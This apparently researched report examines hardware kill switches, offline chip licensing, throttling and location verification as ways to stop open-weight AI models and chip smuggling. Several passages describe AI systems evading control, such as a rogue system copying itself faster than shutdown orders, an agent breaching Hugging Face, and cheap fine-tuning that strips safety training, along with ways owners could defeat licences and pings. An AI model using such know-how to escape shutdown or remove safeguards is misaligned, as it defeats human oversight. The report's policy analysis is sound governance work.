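# Hardware kill switches as a way to shut down open-weight AI models

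## Why public weights leave chips as a possible point of control

A hardware kill switch is a mechanism in a computer chip, or in its low-level control software, that lets an outside party stop the chip from working. Researchers and officials have proposed such switches for AI accelerators, the specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that perform AI computations in data centres. Part of the interest comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers cannot switch them off once other people have copies. Every copy still needs a chip to run on, but people disagree about whether that dependence could give anyone a usable off switch.

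### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that reads them. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights, of which a large model has billions, until the model predicts its training text well. After that the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference. The chip turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

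Inference needs no contact with the developer. It also takes far less computing than training. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can therefore run in many places that could not have trained it, and that these places tend to be smaller and harder to spot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight when its weights are freely available for download. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. There are good reasons to publish weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes open release of the most capable systems, but it lists private local use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a handful of providers as benefits.

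The alternative is hosting, in which the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send text in and get text back. A host can monitor use, limit it, close accounts, update safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

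No developer could do that to a downloaded model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied its open-weight models, concedes that after release determined attackers could retrain them for harm and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary on a spectrum of access from in-house use to full release.

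Users can also change their copies. They can fine-tune a model (train it a little further on new examples), prune it (delete weights that contribute little), quantize it (store each weight with less precision, so the model fits on a smaller machine) or merge it with another model. Developers who plan an open release therefore have to consider a range of possible variants, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and today's safeguards typically fail on some of them. For example, a model's refusal to help with a weapon comes from training, and more training can remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to prevent such removal. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data seems harder to undo, but a developer has to do it before release.

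*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share this weakness. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a closed model on ten hostile examples through OpenAI's own service compromised its safety training for under $0.20. Safeguards can be removed easily in both cases, but the host of a closed model can then delete the altered version and close the account. Most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive, and identifies the few who are highly motivated as the concern.

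### The gap in the AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known kill-switch bill in the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, deals with hosted models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

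The Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security issue rules, within 90 days of enactment, requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary could order such steps after a serious incident, subject to appeal. Two definitions fix the scope:

- A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
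- A covered entity operates such a system, offers it to third parties "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year.

The Act exempts any entity that operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It does not cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home for their own purposes, or a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them. The Act does not exempt open weights as such. Read literally, it would cover a cloud company that earned $500 million a year from serving a sufficiently expensive open-weight model, but an order to that company would stop only the copies on its own servers.

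Lieu told CNBC on 6 August 2026 that the Act as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" (his office republished the interview as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*). His reason was that the government can't work with the developer to fix such a model, because people have already taken it and can change whatever they like. He did not rule out bringing open-weight models into an alert system later.

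The Secretary must update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering, among other factors, how developers make the weights available. A future rule could therefore in principle cover open-weight developers. They would then have to keep the ability to stop inference on machines they do not own, which none of them can do with today's chips. In practice, this would probably ban them from publishing weights.

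In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy had tried to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

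### Where a running system can stop

If the developer has no way to shut a model down, someone else might. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options into levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch there, who need not be the developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and a network provider can block one address or many.

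Colgan and colleagues arrange a similar set of options as a ladder for stopping a rogue AI system and explain why each might fail. They address loss of control over systems in US facilities, but the ladder works well enough for examining what happens to a downloaded copy.

A model-level shutdown by the developer fails if copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control. With an open-weight model, this is normally the case from the day of release.

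The next possible point of control is the host, such as a data-centre operator, who can turn off the machines. But the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time. With open weights, the host may also be the person misusing the model.

Network disconnection requires the cooperation of many private firms, and one missed path is enough to defeat it. It also doesn't prevent harm that needs no network, since a model on a local machine can still give its owner harmful instructions offline.

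Cutting the electricity is the crudest option. The authorities would first have to find the right building, and even then it might keep running. Colgan and colleagues report that in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

The chip is at the bottom of the stack, alongside power. Today, whoever has the machine decides whether to stop the chip. A hardware kill switch would let the manufacturer or a regulator stop it without the host's cooperation. This ability is the main new element of the proposals, and most objections to them stem from it.

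*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is a particularly effective point of intervention compared with data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Unlike a file of weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, an advanced chip is made in a factory and is in one place at a time.

### Signatures, firmware and secure boot

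The chip proposals rely on digital signatures, which let a machine check who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may know.

RSA, a widely used scheme, shows the principle with small numbers. Let the public key be the pair (3, 33) and the private key be 7. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key: 16³ = 4,096, and dividing by 33 leaves 4, the original message. If somebody changes the message, the two numbers no longer match. A forger would need the 7, which is easy to work out here because 33 is just 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and there is no publicly known way to split those on existing computers. (In practice the signer signs a short fingerprint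 of the message, so the message can be any length.)

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic operation. A manufacturer can change how a chip behaves after sale by issuing new firmware. If the chip accepted firmware from any source, an owner who disliked a restriction could load a version without it.

Secure boot closes off that route. When the power comes on, a small security component checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and the chip starts only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection adds a counter that records the oldest permitted version. The counter only goes up, so the owner can't return to older signed firmware that lacks the restriction. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product documentation to show that the H100 already has both features. The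 Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, has pointed out that similar modules on other devices deter theft and keep out unauthorised applications.

A chip can also hold its own private key and use it to sign a statement about its identity and firmware version, a process called attestation. A remote server can then verify which chip it is communicating with, provided nobody has extracted the key.

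### The three proposals

Location verification checks where a chip is. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply, which gives the maximum distance between them. An authority can use this to detect that a chip has moved, but the check doesn't by itself disable the chip. The Chip Security Act, US legislation on exported chips, takes this approach.

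Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, a small signed file that identifies the chip and allows it a fixed amount of use. When that amount runs out, the chip stops working until it gets a new licence. The chip doesn't need a permanent connection, because its owner can request licences by email or through a website and load them by hand.

Remote disablement means stopping a chip from afar, either by sending it a command or by withholding something it needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one form, a co-processor on the chip that requires a continuing supply of signed certificates from another party. Remote disablement overlaps with offline licensing, because a regulator who stops renewing offline licences disables the chips remotely after a delay.

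*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based location timing as feasible in the near term, while hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing still need research and development. It classes the politics of remote disablement as speculative. Petrie is more optimistic about a cheaper, firmware-based version of licensing, which existing chips could perhaps support within a year, though with weaker protection against physical attack.

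Petrie wrote with export controls and the training of frontier models in mind. A mechanism that works well for those purposes could work poorly for stopping inference on an open-weight model. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of accelerators for a long time, whereas a finished model may run on a few chips, or on hardware that no licensing scheme covers.

### What a shutdown has to achieve

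To shut down an open-weight model, someone with the authority to order it must be able to stop the copies that matter in time, without unacceptable expense or disruption.

Usually only a small share of a model's copies need to be shut down. A copy that summarises email on a laptop can keep running, but a switch that stopped most copies and missed one that was breaking into hospital networks would have failed.

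How quickly a shutdown must take effect depends on the incident. A chip whose licence has a month left can keep working for that month, a delay that might be acceptable against a slow build-up of smuggled chips but useless against an attack under way. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

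The main drawback of disabling chips is that it also stops other work. An accelerator that runs a dangerous model at night may run a company's ordinary software by day, and disabling it would stop both. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, and warn that broader action causes more collateral damage.

Legal authority is another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control, even though how to do so is well understood. Officials would face the same problem with a chip that could shut down within a second of receiving a command if no statute authorized anyone to send it.

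## The case for chips that stop without a renewed licence

A regulator who wants to stop a downloaded model usually doesn't know where all the copies are. Offline licensing makes this less of an obstacle, because a chip under the scheme stops unless someone renews its licence. The regulator needs only a list of the chips it is willing to keep running. This is the strongest argument for using licensing to shut down open-weight models, although most of the people who designed the schemes had other targets in mind.

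### What the designers wanted to stop

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) mainly with smuggling in mind. An export control takes effect when a company ships a chip, and the government has little control over where the chip goes afterwards. The government could restrict sales more widely, but American firms then lose customers, and foreign buyers are encouraged to look for suppliers outside the United States. The report proposes that data-centre AI chips should need an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The government could then allow more sales and cut off only the buyers who broke the terms.

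They also argued for starting early. A few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so few governments would have to agree. The feature could be built into chips and left unused until a threat appeared. If a government waited for the threat before acting, the hardware would take months or years to arrive. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave the rest of computing almost unaffected.

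Ten days after the CNAS report, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The paper also deals with export controls, and its aim, according to the subtitle, is to find technical solutions that would let the government exempt chips it otherwise restricts.

James Petrie's firmware proposal also targeted smuggling and frontier training, but he mentions that regulators could withhold licences from chip owners in general if a frontier system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. This comes closest to shutting down a public model, since it would work regardless of who had the weights.

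Campaigners for a pause in AI development want to act before a dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training runs above an agreed amount of computation. They don't trust safety tests to trigger a pause, because a test can only look for dangers somebody has thought of. Under their scheme, a national regulator or treaty body would renew chip licences automatically in normal times and refuse to renew them in high-risk cases, even for chips with no internet connection.

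Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to such an agreement. They also concentrate on large training runs. They write that monitoring inference is harder because an inspector has to know about every running copy. They see promise in keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre, which is impossible once a developer has published them.

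Using licences to halt public models therefore extends these arguments, and only a few authors have moved toward it. Aarne, Fist and Withers list agreements on large-scale "training and deployment" among the later uses of their mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues say that licences could control deployment as well as development where the risks justify it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes furthest, proposing hardware governance in place of restrictions on open models. Chips would regularly report their compliance to a licensing authority, and machines that are often offline would need periodic reauthorisation. The paper concedes that chips already in use would stay outside the scheme for a long time.

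### The firmware design, step by step

In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence file has three entries: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity of the chip it is for, and a serial number of its own. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. Modern chips tick more than a billion times a second.) The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then does the following:

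1. At power-on, secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence and checks it. The device identity must match the chip, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence used before, the allowance must be a sensible number, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute anything until its owner supplies one that does.
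4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, then adds the allowance to its usage meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The regulator's public key is inside the firmware, so an owner who replaced it with their own key would change the firmware, and the chip would fail the check in step 1. In step 4, the chip records the serial number before it raises the meter. If it raised the meter first, an owner might be able to cut the power before the chip recorded the number, and then use the same licence again.

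The record of used licences is the hardest part to build. An owner can copy the contents of ordinary flash memory, use up a licence, and write the old contents back so the licence looks unused. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny links in the chip that the firmware can change once, permanently. Chips already use memory of this kind to block old firmware. If a chip has no secure memory to spare, it could generate a random request each time it starts, and the regulator could sign that request. The chip wouldn't have to store a record of used licences, but it would need a new signature from the regulator every time it restarted.

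Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, such as measuring the energy a chip draws, the multiplications it performs or the data it moves to and from memory. Counting cycles is simple partly because the firmware doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. Petrie expects it to be easier to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. But because the firmware doesn't distinguish between kinds of work, a refused renewal stops harmless work as well as dangerous work.

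### Why no command has to reach the chip

An off command works only if it reaches the chip, and the owner can block it by unplugging a cable or moving the machine into a shielded room. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has cut it off from the internet. He therefore calls for a deadman's switch, which acts when a signal fails to arrive, much as a train's brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle. An owner who blocks all messages to a licensed chip also blocks the next licence, so the chip stops when its current licence runs out.

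Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check from firmware into thousands of small circuits spread across a new chip, mainly to make physical attacks harder. It also ties each licence to a random number, which a circuit generates and the owner forwards to the authority. This would make it harder for owners to save licences for later. But every circuit's allowance is zero when the power comes on, so after a power cut, a data centre would need new licences for all its chips before it could do any work.

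Because each licence names a particular device, a regulator can refuse a licence to one chip, one owner or an entire country. This is useful against smuggling, where the regulator wants to disable specific missing chips. To stop an open-weight model, the regulator must either find out which licensed chips are running it or stop a whole group of chips that includes them. The scheme in Petrie's 2024 paper would let regulators ask applicants about their location and the purpose of their work. A regulator could make owners promise not to run a banned model and refuse to renew the licence of anyone caught breaking the promise, but the firmware would not detect violations.

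### How long a licence should last

The length of a licence determines how fast a shutdown can be. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

If the regulator stopped issuing licences today, a chip at the end of its allowance would stop almost at once, and one that had just renewed would run for nearly a week. If renewal dates were spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 3.4 days.

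This assumes that owners have no spare licences. Petrie's design would ideally let a chip store several, so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt work, but a chip with four spares could keep running for up to 34 days. To limit stockpiling, he suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chip has attested that it used the old ones. The authority can also control how long an emergency shutdown might take by deciding how many licences to issue at a time.

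A chip's memory also limits how short licences can be. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused eFuse bits. Suppose it can record 100 licences and has to last five years. Each licence must then cover about 18 days. If the regulator issued the 6.8-day licences instead, the chip would run out of space in less than two years.

Restarts make this worse, because in Petrie's firmware design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. A chip that restarted every week would use up its 100 entries in 100 weeks, even if each licence lasted 18 days.

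The following figures are for chips that run continuously at 1.7 gigahertz, with no restarts and no spare licences. The last column is for an operator with 100,000 chips, roughly the number O'Gara and colleagues give for a large frontier training project.

| Licence length | Licences per chip over five years | Longest delay before a chip stops | Renewals per day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
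| 1 hour | 43,800 | 1 hour | 2,400,000 |
| 1 day | 1,825 | 1 day | 100,000 |
| 6.8 days (10¹⁵ cycles) | 268 | 6.8 days | 14,700 |
| 18.25 days | 100 | 18.25 days | 5,500 |
| 30 days | 61 | 30 days | 3,300 |

A server could probably handle even the largest of these numbers, since the files are small and owners can automate most of the work. The greater problem with short licences is server failure. With hourly licences, an hour-long outage at the licensing authority would stop every chip in the scheme, including those in hospitals and banks. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, to give people time to restore the connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. Frequent renewals would be especially awkward for facilities that keep their machines offline for security.

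More secure memory would remove one constraint. Petrie calculates that 2,000 bits per circuit would be enough to record daily licences over five years, and designs based on random numbers don't need this record. But a chip that can run for a week without a new licence can also run a dangerous model for a week after the authority decides to stop it.

### Why a limit on training may not stop inference

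A large training run needs so many licences that a regulator would almost certainly notice. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a run of that size would need at least 17,000 of Petrie's sample licences.

Running a finished model takes far fewer licences than training one. A chip that produces 40 fragments of text per second, a plausible speed for one user of a mid-sized model, would produce more than 23 million on a single licence. An allowance much too small for training can therefore be more than enough for misuse of a finished model, and the regulator would have to refuse the licence altogether to stop that misuse.

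The same difference matters for RAND's version of offline licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that in this version, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its computing performance instead of halting. A three-month training run would take about 25 years. If inference slowed by the same factor, an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take about 33 minutes. That would cripple an automated attack that depends on thousands of answers, but somebody who wanted one set of instructions for a weapon could wait.

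A throttle on arithmetic alone might not slow inference much. To produce each fragment of text, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and when it serves a single user, it typically spends more time on fetching than on arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues note that a throttle could instead limit memory transfers, or every function of the chip.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, measured how much this choice matters. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, on calculations typical of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They then restricted one part of the memory system at a time:

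- Making the L2 cache, a store of data that the whole chip shares, eight times slower to respond cut the speed of text generation by 80%. It made almost no difference to the earlier stage, in which the model reads the user's prompt.
- Cutting the size of that cache to an eighth did the opposite. Prompt reading slowed by up to 80% and text generation hardly changed.

A throttle designed for training could therefore miss the part of inference that matters. Ma and Forzani prefer a gradual slowdown to a full stop, because stopping the chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. Their results come entirely from simulation, and they do not say who or what would decide that a model is dangerous enough to slow down.

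### What chipmakers have built

Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could produce a firmware proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. In his best case, the firmware would be deployed within a year, including on some chips already sold. Aarne, Fist and Withers expected leading firms to need between 18 months and four years to develop hardware with adequate physical security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites their estimate that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have that security.

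Petrie's best-case year ended in 2025, and no chipmaker appears to have built or publicly tested such a scheme on an AI accelerator. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed hardware off-switches in its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. In July, Ma and Forzani also described the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. The estimates may still be right, because they were about how long the work would take once a manufacturer took it on, but anyone who wants licensed chips in 2026 is still at the beginning of those timelines.

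The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which RAND and several later authors cite as a precedent. Customers buy licences that unlock particular features of Intel's Xeon server processors. Intel's documentation describes certificates for the processor's state and its usage meter, which the processor can attest to. Most parts of a licensing scheme therefore already exist in a commercial product. But Intel's customers pay for extra features and have agreed to the arrangement. A regulator's licence would control whether the chip worked at all, and some owners would have strong reasons to break it. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who also cite Intel, rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering.

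Chipmakers also need a reason to build a feature that their customers may dislike. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that the US government promise access to export markets in return for specified security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain, with stricter export rules only for less secure chips, and lists offline licensing among the features that could help a chip avoid them. A manufacturer could then earn more by installing the switch than by leaving it out. But the incentive covers only chips that a government would otherwise restrict, so it gives manufacturers little reason to put the switch in chips for domestic customers, who can run open-weight models too.

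Some interest has come from inside the AI industry, for a different reason. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025. "It has to be built into the hardware," he said, as TechRadar reported. Ho argued that today's safety software assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can cut the power, while "the models are really devious". *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025) lists the features he wanted: real-time kill switches, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and protected areas within chips for critical processes.

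Ho was talking about AI agents that run for long periods in large computing clusters. The operator of such a cluster wants the switch to work and can keep a connection open for it, so a direct command could stop the chips much faster than waiting for a licence to expire. That switch would not stop a downloaded copy on someone else's hardware unless that hardware also had a switch that an outside party could trigger.

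OpenAI has since developed its own inference chip, called Jalapeño. In August 2026, the company published a summary of a talk in which Ho presented early results. The summary covers the chip's speed and how OpenAI's models helped design it, but does not mention a kill switch.

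## The case for tracking chips without disabling them

Many people who want tighter control over AI chips want to know where exported chips end up, so that the US government can catch smugglers, but don't want anyone to be able to switch the chips off. The Chip Security Act, a bill based on this idea, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. These checks weren't designed to stop a model, but they are much closer to adoption than offline licensing. Nvidia already offers software that reports where its chips are, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill.

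### Where exported chips go

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, gave two reasons why smuggling is easy. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, so US police have little chance to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

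Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, puts the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion. The two estimates may rest on different methods, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable number for 2025. Feldgoise warned that all such totals are very uncertain. Indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, but researchers can only model undetected smuggling.

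Trade records offer a partial check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap were smuggled chips, the average value implied by the CAIS Action Fund's figures would put their number at roughly 65,000 to 90,000. Malaysia would then be a large route but far from the only one. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also identifies university purchases as a likely route.

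### How a ping locates a chip

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared ways of checking a chip's location and preferred one that measures delay. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls the servers at known places "landmarks". A basic check works like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
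3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare a reply in advance.
4. The landmark works out how far the signal could have travelled in the time.
5. Other landmarks can repeat the check. The chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed:

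distance ≤ 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A round trip of 1 ms therefore means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Signing also takes time. If it took 5 ms and the verifier didn't allow for it, a chip in the next room could appear to be up to 500 km away.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network.

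This asymmetry suits export control, where an honest owner wants to prove that a chip is still in a permitted place. Singapore is more than 1,900 km from the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in under 19 ms over ordinary fibre, it can't be in either place. The check can be quite imprecise and still work at that distance, but it is harder close to China. To prove it wasn't on the mainland, a chip would have to answer a landmark in Taipei, less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, in under 2 ms.

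Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per ms, faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the larger distances in the last column.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance through air |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km | 48 km |
| 0.8 ms | 80 km | 120 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 19 ms | 1,900 km | 2,850 km |

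The first two rows correspond to published accuracy claims. CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund says about 50 miles (80 km). IAPS gives a range of about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation method and other conditions.

A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming that signals travel at the slower speeds typical of the public internet. But IAPS points out that an adversary could use dark fibre, private cable that avoids the usual congestion and detours. The reply would then arrive sooner than the verifier expected, making the chip appear closer than it is. Using the physical limit in the table avoids this weakness but produces larger circles.

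The check also depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could load it onto a small computer beside the landmark and run the chip in another country.

### Pings compared with GPS and inspections

GPS is far more precise than a ping, with a typical error of 3 to 100 metres. But the chip would have to report its own position, and IAPS says equipment costing about $200 can feed a receiver false satellite signals. Data centres may also block the real signals. Methods that use nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers are accurate to perhaps 50 to 500 metres, but they rely on insecure public infrastructure and typically need an antenna on the chip. IAPS thinks either approach is probably good enough to track the chips of a company that greatly fears being caught, but not those of a company with a strong incentive to cheat.

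CSET's October 2026 study covered more options and reached a similar conclusion. It assessed whether geolocation, physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios covering a very wide range of assumptions, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never caught more chips per dollar than pings, although this result comes from a model and not from a trial with real smugglers. CSET would still use inspectors, especially to follow up suspicious results. Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

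Pings are cheap because they need no new hardware. IAPS estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. By the CAIS Action Fund's figures, 30 smuggled chips are worth more than that. IAPS thinks pings could soon handle the narrow task of showing that chips are outside restricted countries, but it leaves several problems open, including where to put the landmarks.

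Some data centres have no outside network connection, so nobody can ping their chips from outside. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act would let such a facility accept on-site audits instead, or let a US-headquartered company certify that it has the chips under its secure control. Certification costs little but depends on the company's honesty and its knowledge of its own sites. Audits give independent evidence, but only for the day of the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive.

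### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and unaltered, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

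On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

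Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for customers who refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and not on the older H100. That may be a limit of the product more than of the hardware, since the CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes of ping-based verification exist on the H100.

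Customers may accept tracking if it helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle", but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

The CAIS Action Fund makes the same argument for tracking that CNAS made for licensing. In its explainer on the Act, the group says verification would let American companies export more while BIS focused its limited resources on smugglers.

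### The clause against kill switches

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill required "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 before export. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports the bill, has said that an exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

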